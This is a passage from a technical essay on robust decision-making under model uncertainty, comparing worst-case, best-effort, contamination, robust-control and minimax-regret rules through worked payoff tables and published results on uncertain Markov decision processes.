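Adding the second step of the algorithm raised all these figures to 100%. It increased the running time from about 2 seconds to 4 on the two smaller grids and by about 11% on the largest. In a second set of tests, Abate and colleagues used their own implementation and a different kind of rectangular set. Without tie-breaking, the share of better actions was 0%, about 50% or 100%, depending on the order. Either the second or the third step alone raised it to 100%, and the third added less than 10% to the running time.

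The experiments are a proof of concept, since Abate and colleagues designed the grids to produce exact ties. But they show that the order of lines in a file can determine most of what a "robust" agent does, and that a designer who looked only at the guaranteed value would not notice the problem.

### Games that nobody can be sure of winning

The idea of a best-effort policy comes from games in which a player either wins or loses. A winning strategy succeeds however the environment behaves. If none exists, every strategy loses in its worst case, so a serious attempt ranks no higher than giving up when strategies are judged by their worst case. In *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, Faella (2008) compared several criteria for choosing a strategy from positions where the player cannot force a win. According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Faella concluded that admissible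 strategies, which no other strategy dominates, may be a good choice.

Computer scientists later applied the idea to synthesis, the automatic construction of a strategy from a formal description of a goal. In 2021, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proved in *Best-Effort Synthesis: Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up* that finding a best-effort strategy is in the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis. The running time of both can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the description.

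Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel through a door that somebody else may keep shut forever. Ordinary synthesis finds no winning strategy. But a best-effort strategy always exists (*Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, 2023), and it avoids anything that would needlessly prevent success. The robot would go to the door and walk through if it opened. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how a best-effort strategy secures the goal if the environment cooperates enough to bring it within the agent's control. If a winning strategy exists from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so in these games the agent gives up no safety by following one.

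Winning and best effort no longer match when outcomes have costs. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (2024) shows that a strategy certain to reach its goal can be inadmissible, and that an admissible strategy can be overly optimistic. The paper therefore proposes looking for strategies that are both admissible and winning. Abate and colleagues similarly require both a best worst case and best effort. They needed new proofs because earlier work on games with chance allowed a transition probability to be anything between 0 and 1, whereas a robust MDP restricts it to a narrower range.

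### Exact ties and near ties

In version 1 of the payoff table, Steady, Build and Party tie at 0 in the first step, and the second step breaks the tie by picking Build, which has the highest payoff in Ordinary. In version 2, Party is the only act with the best worst case, so the algorithm stops at the first step and returns Party. Build is also a best-effort policy there, since nothing dominates it, but the first step rules it out.

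The two-state example is just as fragile. If a₁ also gave a reward of 0.001 each time the agent used it, it would be worth 0.01 at ξ = 0, where a₂ is worth nothing. The algorithm would then return a₁, even though a₂ is worth 1.7 more at ξ = 0.5. A tiny change in a payoff can therefore reverse the agent's choice and make it do much worse at ξ = 0.5. Maskin's continuity condition rules out this kind of jump.

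Even when there is an exact tie, the choice of tie-breaker matters. Suppose we add a third scenario, Drought, to version 1.

| Act | Ordinary | Drought | Doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Build | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Party | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without Doomed, the worst-case rule picks Steady, which guarantees 6. With Doomed, all three acts tie in the worst case, so the algorithm compares their best cases and picks Build. Adding a scenario in which the agent's choice makes no difference turns a very cautious agent into a very optimistic one. This violates Maskin's other condition, that such scenarios should not affect which acts are best. Neither Steady nor Build dominates the other, so the definition of best effort allows both.

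A natural alternative is to compare the next-worst outcomes when the worst ones tie, a rule that economists call leximin. It picks Steady with or without Doomed. Leximin is harder to apply when the models form a continuous range. In the two-state example, there is no next-worst model after ξ = 0. The third step of the algorithm is a partial substitute, since it uses models very close to the worst one. Designers who want to stay cautious could try it before the second step. Picking the highest total, as in Grand-Clément's proof, also favours Steady here, by 12 to 11. But if the designers split Ordinary into two scenarios with the same payoffs, Build would have the higher total, 21 to 18, because adding up the values gives every listed scenario equal weight.

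As a possible next step, Abate and colleagues suggest looking for best-effort policies among all those whose worst case is close to the best possible. This would help in version 2. If the designers tolerate a loss of 1 point in the worst case, all three acts qualify, and choosing by the best case selects Build. If they tolerate only 0.1, the agent must choose Party at least 90% of the time, and the best such mixture scores 3.7 in Ordinary. If Party scored only 0.01 in Doomed, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow Build.

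Near ties are harder to compute with than exact ones. An algorithm can find exact ties by checking each state separately, but the small losses from near ties add up over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, losing 0.01 at every step reduces the total by 0.1, so the loss a policy can accept in one state depends on how much it loses in others.

The size of the tolerance is a more basic problem. In Li and colleagues' example, a tolerance of 1 would send the agent left along the 100-step chain, because that route has the higher best case. The agent would risk losing 0.63 to gain 0.01, which is the mistake worst-case optimization was meant to prevent. With the same tolerance in version 2, the agent gives up 1 point in Doomed to gain 7 in Ordinary. A limit on the worst-case loss cannot distinguish these two trades because it doesn't include the gain, whereas minimax regret compares the losses in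 both scenarios.

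## Planners that expect ruin at every step

Designers can also limit how often the imaginary opponent may interfere, so that one hopeless model doesn't determine the agent's whole plan. In the contamination model, the opponent picks the next state with a small probability R at each step, and otherwise the world follows the estimated probabilities. Statisticians have used this idea since the 1960s for data with a small share of arbitrary errors. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) applied it to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards it receives. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems exposed to random disturbances, attacks or outliers, and researchers still use it, for example in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*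 (2026).

The limit works well for a single decision, but over many steps the small risks accumulate, and the planner acts as if it had little future to plan for.

### A constant risk of ruin

Let p(s′|s,a) be the estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. The opponent may replace p with any mixture (1 − R)p + Rq, where q is a probability distribution of its choice. To do the most harm, it puts all of q on the state with the lowest value. The value of each state therefore satisfies

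$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') + \gamma R\, \min_{s'} V(s') \right]$$

which is the equation that robust value iteration solves for this uncertainty set. Now suppose the worst state is a ruin that gives no reward and has no exit. Its value is 0, so the last term disappears:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \right]$$

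This is the equation of an ordinary planner with a discount factor of γ(1 − R). *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to solve robust problems with ordinary algorithms.

The policies can match even if the worst state's value is not exactly 0. If R is the same for every state and action, the last term in the first equation is a constant, so it shifts all values by the same amount and does not change which policy is best. How bad the ruin is matters only if the agent's actions can lead there in the estimated model.

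With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the new discount factor is 0.891. A common measure of how far ahead a planner looks is 1/(1 − γ), which falls from 100 steps to about 9. A reward of 10 due in 25 steps is worth 7.8 to the ordinary planner but only 0.56 to the robust one, which therefore chooses a reward of 1 now instead. The robust planner makes this choice when R is above about 8%.

The contamination model fixes both failures in the payoff table, where there is only one decision. If the opponent can impose Doomed with probability at most R, the planner chooses like an agent that maximizes its average payoff and assigns Doomed probability R, so it picks Build in both versions as long as R is below 7/8.

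But the planner becomes reckless again if Build takes time. Suppose Build yields its 10 points only after 12 steps, while Party yields 3 at once. With R = 0.1 at each step, Build is worth only about 2.8, even without ordinary discounting, so the planner picks Party.

A short horizon is reasonable if the chance of ruin at every step is 10%, because the agent then has only a 7% chance of lasting 25 steps. But R is an upper limit on what the opponent may do, and the true risk could be zero. The planner treats this limit as the true risk, so it gives up later reward even if the estimated model is right. If R is 1, the discount factor is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. The planner is then paralyzed again, because actions with the same immediate reward tie, however different their later consequences.

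Wang and Zou built the contamination model into Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts its estimates after every step. Their version weights the state the agent reached by 1 − R and the worst state anywhere by R. They proved that it finds the best robust policy and learns about as fast as ordinary Q-learning. In their tests, it earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning when the training model was wrong. But since R is the same everywhere, ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) should eventually learn the same policy.

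### Risks that depend on the action

Caution becomes useful when R depends on the agent's actions. The discount factor is then γ(1 − R(s,a)), so riskier actions shorten the planner's horizon more. For instance, a robot can reach a prize worth 10 by a bridge in 5 steps or by a detour in 20. The table shows the value of each route with γ = 0.99.

| Risk of ruin at each step | Bridge | Detour |
|---|---|---|
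| None | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 10% on both routes | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% on the bridge, 1% on the detour | 5.6 | 6.7 |

When the risk is the same on both routes, the robust planner prefers the bridge even more strongly than the ordinary planner does. When the bridge is more dangerous, the robust planner takes the detour. Caution also helps on Li and colleagues' chain of states, because the agent can avoid the risk by going right.

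The agent can also influence its risk if the opponent has limited reach. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the opponent move the agent only to a neighbouring state. A robot could then fall if it is walking along a cliff but not if it is in the middle of a field, so the planner has a reason to stay away from the edge even if R is the same everywhere.

A shorter horizon can also help in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a car-racing game with two constraints, one on slow driving and one on driving near the edge of the track. They treated leaving the track as ruin. They trained policies with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90, then changed the car's power, inertia, brakes or steering. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the horizon from 20 steps to 10. The policies with shorter horizons kept to the constraints better, and for some changes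 to the steering they also scored higher.

Part of the benefit probably comes from the constraints. Zhang and colleagues kept the required levels set for a discount factor of 0.95, so a planner that gives less weight to the future needs a safety margin to meet them. A driver can also do a lot to stay on the track, unlike an agent facing unavoidable ruin. The experiment used only one game and three random seeds.

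### States that the agent never sees in training

So far, the planner has had an estimated model. A learner must first collect data, and the worst case may lie in states it never visits in training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this problem support shift in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, because the support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes it allows.

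The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. After training, the opponent can move it to the bad state with probability ρ at each step. One of the two actions in the bad state is more likely to lead back to the good state, but the agent doesn't know which because it has never been in the bad state.

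Suppose that ρ is 0.1 and that, in the estimated model, the better action succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. In a three-step episode, choosing the wrong action in the bad state lowers the worst-case value by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A learner with no information can do no better than guess, so it loses 0.03 per episode on average. More training doesn't reduce this average loss. Lu and colleagues prove that, for problems of this kind, any learning algorithm's total loss grows at least in proportion to ρHK, where H is the number of steps per episode and K is the number of episodes.

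A simulator that could start the agent in the bad state would solve the problem. Reaching that state only very rarely in training would not be enough. If the agent reached it with probability 2⁻ᴴ in an episode of H steps, it would need about a billion 30-step episodes to get there once.

Lu and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the lowest worst-case value of any state is 0, which they call vanishing minimal value. The simplest way to meet this condition is to include a fail state, which gives no reward and has no exit. Researchers had already assumed fail states in offline learning. In an inventory problem, Lu and colleagues treat a backlog of orders above a fixed limit as a fail state. The condition also holds without a fail state if the opponent can block the only route from some state to a reward, as in Abate and colleagues' two-state example.

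A fail state makes learning easier because the worst the opponent can do is send the agent there, and nothing the agent does there matters. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the opponent then never increases the chance of moving to any other state. States that are rare in training therefore remain rare in the worst case, so gaps in the agent's knowledge of them do little harm.

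Lu and colleagues use a slightly stronger opponent than the contamination model does. It may move a total probability of ρ from any states to any others, so it takes from the best states first. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 10 or 4, the fail state is worth 0, and ρ is 0.1. The opponent moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the fail state, which leaves an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Contamination reduces both probabilities by 10%, which leaves 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Lu and colleagues show that their version is equivalent to discounting by 1 − ρ and then taking a worst case only over states that the agent can reach in training.

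Their algorithm learns a nearly optimal robust policy from a number of episodes roughly proportional to

$$\min\{H,\, 1/\rho\}\cdot \frac{H^2 S A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable error. A more powerful opponent makes learning easier. With H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the first factor is 10 instead of 100, partly because the planner cares less about the distant future and has less to learn about it.

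However, the assumption can remove the most useful part of a problem. If we add a fail state to the example with the good and bad states, the opponent sends the agent there instead of to the bad state. The agent no longer has to learn how to recover, because recovery is impossible. That is appropriate if the real danger is permanent, but if it is a breakdown the agent could repair, the assumption makes the training problem solvable by leaving out the repair.

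He et al. measure the difficulty without assuming a fail state. For each state, they divide the probability of being there in the worst case by the probability of being there in training, then take the largest ratio over all states, steps and policies. The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to this ratio, and no algorithm can avoid this dependence. They construct examples with A actions where the ratio is 4ᴬ and the total loss over K episodes is at least on the order of 2ᴬ√K. With 10 actions, the ratio is about a million and 2ᴬ is about a thousand. In a small simulation, the learned policies got worse as the ratio grew, as the theory predicts.

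How much the opponent can raise the probability of a rare state also depends on how designers measure the size of the uncertainty set. Suppose a state has a one-in-a-million chance in training, and the opponent has a budget of 0.1. If the budget is the total probability the opponent may move, it can raise the state's chance to 10%. Under two other common measures, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-square divergence, it can raise the chance to only about 1.2% and 0.03%. Under these two measures, the opponent also cannot assign any probability to a state that is impossible in training.

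Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) argue in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* that rarely visited states do not affect these two kinds of set. Their bound for chi-square sets supports this, since it depends on the size of the set and the numbers of states, actions and steps, but not on how rare a state is. Their bound for KL sets is less reassuring because it is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy and contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. For episodes of 5 steps, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹.

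By contrast, He and colleagues construct exponentially hard examples with chi-square sets as well. If both results are correct, these examples must involve very large uncertainty sets or very many states or steps, because the bound of Ghosh and colleagues rules them out otherwise.

### When no control is good enough

Robust control, an older field in engineering and economics, limits the opponent differently. The opponent can interfere at every step, but it pays for each disturbance. Let x be a system's distance from its target, u the controller's correction and w the disturbance. The controller tries to keep both the final distance and the correction small, and the opponent pays θ times the square of its disturbance:

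$$\min_u \; \max_w \; \left[(x+u+w)^2 + u^2 - \theta w^2\right]$$

First take u as given. If θ is above 1, the opponent's best disturbance is w = (x + u)/(θ − 1). Substituting it back leaves k(x + u)² + u², with k = θ/(θ − 1). The controller minimizes this by choosing

$$u = -\frac{k}{k+1}\,x$$

| θ | Best control | Opponent's disturbance | Cost if there is no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | −0.50x | 0 | 0.50x² |
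| 2 | −0.67x | 0.33x | 0.56x² |
| 1.1 | −0.92x | 0.83x | 0.85x² |
| 1.01 | −0.99x | 0.98x | 0.98x² |

As θ falls towards 1, the controller acts more forcefully, up to cancelling the whole distance. If no disturbance comes, this results in nearly twice the loss of the ordinary control.

When θ is below 1, every control has an infinite worst-case cost. A larger disturbance always adds more to the squared distance than to the opponent's penalty, so the opponent can raise the cost without limit whatever the controller does. All controls tie, as all acts do in version 1 of the payoff table. A slight decrease in θ can therefore take the method from recommending very forceful control to favoring none over the others.

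The value of θ at which this happens depends on how far ahead the controller plans. If the same problem lasts for two steps, with the costs added together, θ must be above about 1.71 to avoid it. As the number of steps grows, this limit approaches 2. With θ = 1.5, the controller would find a sensible answer when planning one step ahead but none when planning two.

The same thing happens to controllers that are simply very averse to risk. Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, extended earlier work on controllers that use an exponential function of the cost, which gives extra weight to expensive outcomes. Suppose the disturbance is random, with a normal distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the controller minimizes

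$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda \cdot \text{cost}}\right]$$

where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. The best control is the same as before, with θ = 1/(2λ). At λ = 1/2, which corresponds to θ = 1, the expression becomes infinite for every control.

Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, uses the term "neurotic breakdown" for when the cost is finite at one level of risk aversion but infinite at a higher one, even if every step has a finite cost. *iRiSC* (2021), which applies risk-sensitive control to systems with imperfect observations, describes a similar threshold.

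Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into economics, where the breakdown point limits how much a planner can distrust its model. QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains a model of saving that Hansen and Sargent published with Thomas Tallarini in 1999. In it, a consumer fears that future income will be lower than the estimated model predicts. A parameter σ controls this fear and is zero for an ordinary consumer and negative for a fearful one. If σ falls below a certain limit, the equations have no real solution.

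Above the limit, a fearful consumer makes the same choices as an ordinary consumer with a higher discount factor. With the lecture's parameters, a consumer with a σ of −0.00012 and a discount factor of about 0.9967 saves as much as one with a σ of zero and a discount factor of 0.9971. Economists therefore cannot tell from spending and saving alone how much people distrust their models, although asset prices can provide further evidence.

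In this model, pessimism makes the consumer act more patiently, whereas in the contamination model it makes the planner less patient, because preparation helps only the consumer. The consumer saves more because savings are useful if income falls, while the planner uses savings sooner because nothing has any value after ruin.

### Which models are worth fearing

A planner needs some way to choose θ or R. Hansen and Sargent ask which models the available data could tell apart. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk, and Model Detection*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent use statistical detection theory to work out how much misspecification a decision-maker should fear, given the historical record.

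The procedure starts with a trial value of θ and finds the corresponding worst-case model. It then calculates how often a statistical test, applied to a record as long as the real one, would confuse this model with the estimated one. If the error rate is near 50%, the test can hardly tell the two models apart, so the worst case is a reasonable fear. If the rate is near zero, a test on the real data would almost certainly have detected the difference, so θ is too low and the planner is too pessimistic.

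In the one-step example, suppose the controller always starts at x = 1 and each disturbance includes random noise with a variance of 1. The opponent can then change only the average disturbance, which it shifts by 1/(2θ − 1). With N past observations, a test between the estimated model and one with a shift of m is wrong with probability Φ(−m√N/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the results if the designers accept worst-case models for which this error probability is at least 10%.

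| Past observations | Largest shift allowed | θ | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.12 | −0.91 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 2.45 | −0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 20 | −0.51 |

The controller is close to the breakdown point and acts very forcefully when it has little data, but acts almost like an ordinary controller when it has a lot. Evidence therefore affects its behavior, unlike in the medical examples, where the trial did not change the worst-case choice. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, recommend using these error rates to keep the amount of robustness plausible, and Djeutem and Kasa (2012) discuss them as a check against excessive pessimism in work on exchange rates. The 10% standard is still a choice, and the data cannot determine whether 5% or 20% would be better.

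The same reasoning can set R. Suppose records of similar agents cover 100 steps without ruin. If R were 0.1, the chance of such a record would be only 0.003%, so the data rule out that value. If R were 0.016, the chance would be 20%. A test that chose the risk-free model whenever the records showed no ruin would then be wrong 20% of the time if the risk was real and never if it was not, an average of 10%. With R = 0.016, the earlier discount factor of 0.99 falls only to 0.974. The planner looks about 39 steps ahead and values the reward of 10 due in 25 steps at 5.2, so it no longer prefers a reward of 1 now.

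This works only for disasters that would appear in the records. A vacuum collapse like the one in Bostrom's argument would destroy the records along with everyone who could read them. Any surviving record would be free of such a disaster whatever the value of R, so a long history without one could not show that R is small.

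## Planning for the smallest regret

Minimax regret does not require an estimate of how likely a disaster is if no policy can influence it, because the loss is the same under every policy and cancels when policies are compared.

### Why an unavoidable loss cancels

The regret of a policy π in a model M is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, M) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', M) - V(\pi, M)$$

If every policy has the same value in M, none falls short of the best, so every policy has a regret of 0 there. Regret is never negative, so adding such a model to the uncertainty set doesn't change any policy's largest regret. Minimax regret therefore meets Maskin's condition that scenarios in which all acts have the same outcome should not affect the choice. Lowering every policy's value in a model by the same amount also leaves the regrets unchanged. A low worst-case value can mean either that a policy is bad or that the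 model is hard for every policy, as Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, and regret distinguishes the two cases.

The best payoff in Doomed is 0 in version 1 of the payoff table and 1 in version 2, which gives these regrets:

| Act | Ordinary | Doomed, version 1 | Doomed, version 2 | Largest, version 1 | Largest, version 2 |
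|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Build | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Party | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Build has the smallest maximum regret in both versions. Under this rule, Build's seven-point lead in Ordinary outweighs Party's one-point lead in Doomed. An agent that can randomize does slightly better in version 2 by choosing Build with probability 7/8 and Party otherwise, which limits its expected regret to 7/8 in both scenarios.

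Near ties cause no trouble either. In Abate and colleagues' two-state example, an extra reward of 0.001 for action a₁ made their tie-breaking method choose it. The largest regret is about 1.7 for always taking a₁ and 0.01 for always taking a₂, so a planner comparing the two by regret still chooses a₂. The same planner is cautious when a mistake could lose much more, so it goes right on Li and colleagues' 100-step chain, where the possible loss from going left is much larger. With Drought in the payoff table, the largest regrets are 4 for Steady, 5 for Build and 7 for Party, with or without Doomed, so adding Doomed no longer changes the choice from Steady to Build.

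Minimizing the largest regret also makes learning worthwhile again at Grand-Clément's fork. An agent that knew which action was good would earn about 4.74. Tossing a coin once and then using what it reveals has a regret of 0.45 in both original models, while tossing a coin forever has a regret of 2.37. Always taking the same action has a regret of 4.74 in the model where that action is wrong. In the hopeless model, where both actions lead to the bad state, every policy has a regret of 0.

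### Adding up regret step by step

A planner that makes many decisions needs a way to work out how much each one adds to its regret. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, give an equation for this. In their problems, an agent pays a cost at each step until it reaches a goal. Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s, and C(s,a) the expected cost of taking action a there. The gap of an action is the extra cost of taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

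$$g(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The regret of a policy is then the expected sum of the gaps along its path:

$$\text{reg}(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(s,a)\left[g(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\text{reg}(s',\pi)\right]$$

Suppose the fastest route to the goal takes 10 minutes. A robot spends 2 minutes reaching a place from which the fastest route takes 11 minutes, so the gap is 2 + 11 − 10 = 3. It then follows the fastest route, where every gap is 0, and reaches the goal in 13 minutes, 3 more than necessary. The gaps add up to the extra time because the shortest remaining time from each place along the way is added once and subtracted once. If the robot enters a state where all its actions are equally bad, the gaps there are also 0, so its choices there don't affect the plan.

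An older approximation compares each action only with the one that has the smallest immediate penalty. If the robot's path had the smallest penalty of the available first steps, this method would assign it no regret, even though it led the robot away from the goal.

These equations evaluate a policy in one known model. To find a good policy for many possible models, Rigter and colleagues combined them with robust value iteration. The imaginary opponent may choose a new model at every step, and in each state the planner picks the action whose gap plus later regret is smallest in the worst case. They wrote that this minimizes the largest regret exactly when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) withdrew that claim. The gap at one step depends on the best remaining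 cost, which depends on the model of all later steps. The opponent can use different models to compute the gaps at the first and second steps, and then the terms no longer cancel.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. A traveller can pay for a ferry or a highway at the start, or walk to a junction for free and choose between a tunnel and a bridge. The ferry and tunnel costs are independent.

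| Route | Cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 2 or 8 | 7 |
| Highway | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Junction, then tunnel | 1 or 5 | 3 |
| Junction, then bridge | 3 | 2 |

If the traveller doesn't randomize, the bridge is the best choice by minimax regret, and it always costs 0.4 less than the highway. But the step-by-step method picks the highway, which is a dominated policy. At the junction, the method calculates a regret of 2 for the bridge, because the tunnel might have cost 1. At the start, it calculates a gap of 1 for walking to the junction, because the ferry might cost 2 while the tunnel costs 5. These add up to 3, which is more than the highway's regret of 2.4. No single model produces a regret of 3, since the tunnel would have to cost 5 at the start and 1 at the junction.

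### Holding the opponent to one model

Rigter and colleagues designed the main version of their method for problems in which the uncertainties are linked. In one of their tests, an underwater glider has to cross part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The possible models are 12 forecasts of the currents, one for each hour. As with the drone crossing two valleys, an opponent choosing step by step could combine currents that never occur together.

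In the n-step version, the opponent must keep the same model for n steps, and the planner chooses a plan for all n steps at once. With n = 2, the traveller's planner would consider both decisions together and correctly choose the bridge. As n grows, the problem approaches the original one, in which the opponent must choose one model for the whole journey.

The table shows the average largest regret in three sets of tests. Rigter and colleagues divided each result by the worst method's result on the same problem, so lower scores are better and 1 is the worst possible.

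| Problem | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatments over several days | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Disaster rescue on a grid with swamps and obstacles | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Underwater glider | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The older approximation scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on the treatment problem. Longer plans take more computing time because the problem the planner solves in each state can grow exponentially with n. On the treatment problem, the average time rose from 5 seconds at n = 1 to 78 seconds at n = 3. Rigter's correction does not affect these results, because the uncertainties in all three problems are linked.

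However, the method assumes that some policy reaches the goal whatever the opponent does, and that never reaching it has infinite cost. If a model has no route to the goal, every policy has infinite cost there, and the regret is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, not 0. An unavoidable disaster cancels out of the regret only if the values are finite. A discount factor ensures this when the rewards are bounded, and so does a fixed end date. The treatment problem has a fixed end date, so a patient whom no treatment can help adds the same finite cost under every policy.

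### Why regret is hard to compute

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that it is NP-hard to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over a list of models, when policies have no memory and do not randomize. This means that no known algorithm finds it quickly in every case.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list is met. One condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The agent passes through one state for each variable and chooses true or false there. Each condition has its own model, in which the agent receives a reward as soon as one of its choices meets the condition. An agent that knew the model could always get the reward, so a policy has zero regret in every model exactly when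 its choices solve the puzzle. A fast method for finding such a policy whenever one exists would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Engelen and colleagues prove that even checking whether a policy's regret stays below a limit is hard when uncertainties are independent, although independence makes ordinary worst-case planning fast. The policy and the best alternative face the same unknown transitions, so the opponent has to find a model in which the policy does much worse than the alternative.

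In one of their examples, an agent reaches a dead end with probability x and a state worth 2 otherwise, with a discount factor of 1/2. At the dead end, policy 1 goes back to the start and tries again, while policy 2 gives up. Their values are

$$V_1 = \frac{1-x}{1-x/4}, \qquad V_2 = 1-x$$

When x = 1, trying again and giving up are both worth 0, so the worst-case rule treats them as equally good. The regret of giving up is V₁ − V₂ = x(1 − x)/(4 − x), which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but about 0.07 at x ≈ 0.54. Minimizing regret therefore correctly favours trying again. But a planner would miss the difference if it checked only the extreme values of x, which are enough to find the worst case of either policy.

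### Preparing several policies

A single policy may have a large regret because no one way of acting suits all the possible models. Designers can instead prepare a small portfolio of policies and choose among them later. The regret of a portfolio Π is

$$\max_{M}\left[V^*(M) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi, M)\right]$$

where V*(M) is the best value that any policy can reach in M. This measure assumes that the agent ends up using the best member of the portfolio. In version 1 of the payoff table, Build alone gives a regret of 0, so the designers do not need to prepare anything for Doomed. In version 2, a portfolio of Build and Party has zero regret.

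Engelen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an actuator, the part of a machine that turns commands into motion. Its slip p is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, and the designers can calibrate it for a slip of 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. When calibrated for a slip of c, it succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single choice is c = 1/2, which has a regret of 1/4 if p is 0 or 1. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the largest regret to 1/16, and one of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 reduces it to 1/64. The placement of the calibrations matters as well as their number, since two, at 1/4 and 3/4, also achieve 1/16.

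Lutz and colleagues study cases where people discover the true model shortly before they act. A rescue team, for example, may not learn which roads are blocked until it arrives, and can practise only a few plans in advance. Their algorithm, KAPS, divides the models into groups and finds one policy for each group. It discards a partial solution once it can prove that no completion would beat the best solution found so far, so it finds the best set of policies of a chosen size if given enough time.

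They first compared KAPS with other methods for finding a single policy, with a limit of five minutes per problem. KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 of 13 problems and came within 0.01 of it on the other two. Rigter and colleagues' three-step method matched KAPS on six problems and did worse on seven. On a taxi problem, for instance, its policy's largest regret was 38.9, compared with 12.5 for KAPS.

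Adding a second policy usually reduced the largest regret more than any later addition. The clearest example is Frozen Lake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. In the smallest version, with seven possible layouts, the best single policy had a largest regret of 1.00, about the full value of reaching the goal, so the planner could barely distinguish between policies using minimax regret. With two policies, the largest regret fell to 0.

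Engelen and colleagues also consider agents that do not learn the model in advance. They divide the range of possible models into 100 cells and compute the best policy for the middle of each. They then estimate the regret of every policy in every cell, group policies with similar regrets, and keep one from each group. The table shows the largest regret among 1,000 randomly chosen models, averaged over three such samples, so the true maximum could be higher.

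| Policies in the portfolio | Large drone-navigation problem | Data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The agent then has to find out which policy suits its environment. It tries the policies repeatedly, giving more trials to those that have done well or that it has rarely tried. With ten policies for the data centre, the agent had identified the best one in only about half of the test runs after 10,000 steps. The loss was small by then, because the policies it recommended in the other runs were nearly as good. But this method works only if the agent can survive its mistakes, so the agent could not use it if one wrong choice could destroy the data centre.

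### When an unlikely gain decides

Minimax regret leaves out only what no act can affect. Suppose Party had a value of 20 in Doomed instead of 1. Steady and Build would then each have a largest regret of 20, while Party's would be 7, so Party would be the minimax regret choice.

The agent that minimizes regret switches from Build to Party when Party's payoff in Doomed passes 7, the amount that Party loses in Ordinary. In this table, it chooses between Build and Party as if the two scenarios were equally likely. With a payoff of 20, an agent that maximized its average payoff would pick Party only if the chance of Doomed were above 26%, while the agent that minimizes regret picks it even if the chance is one in a million. Designers therefore still have to decide which scenarios are credible enough to include.

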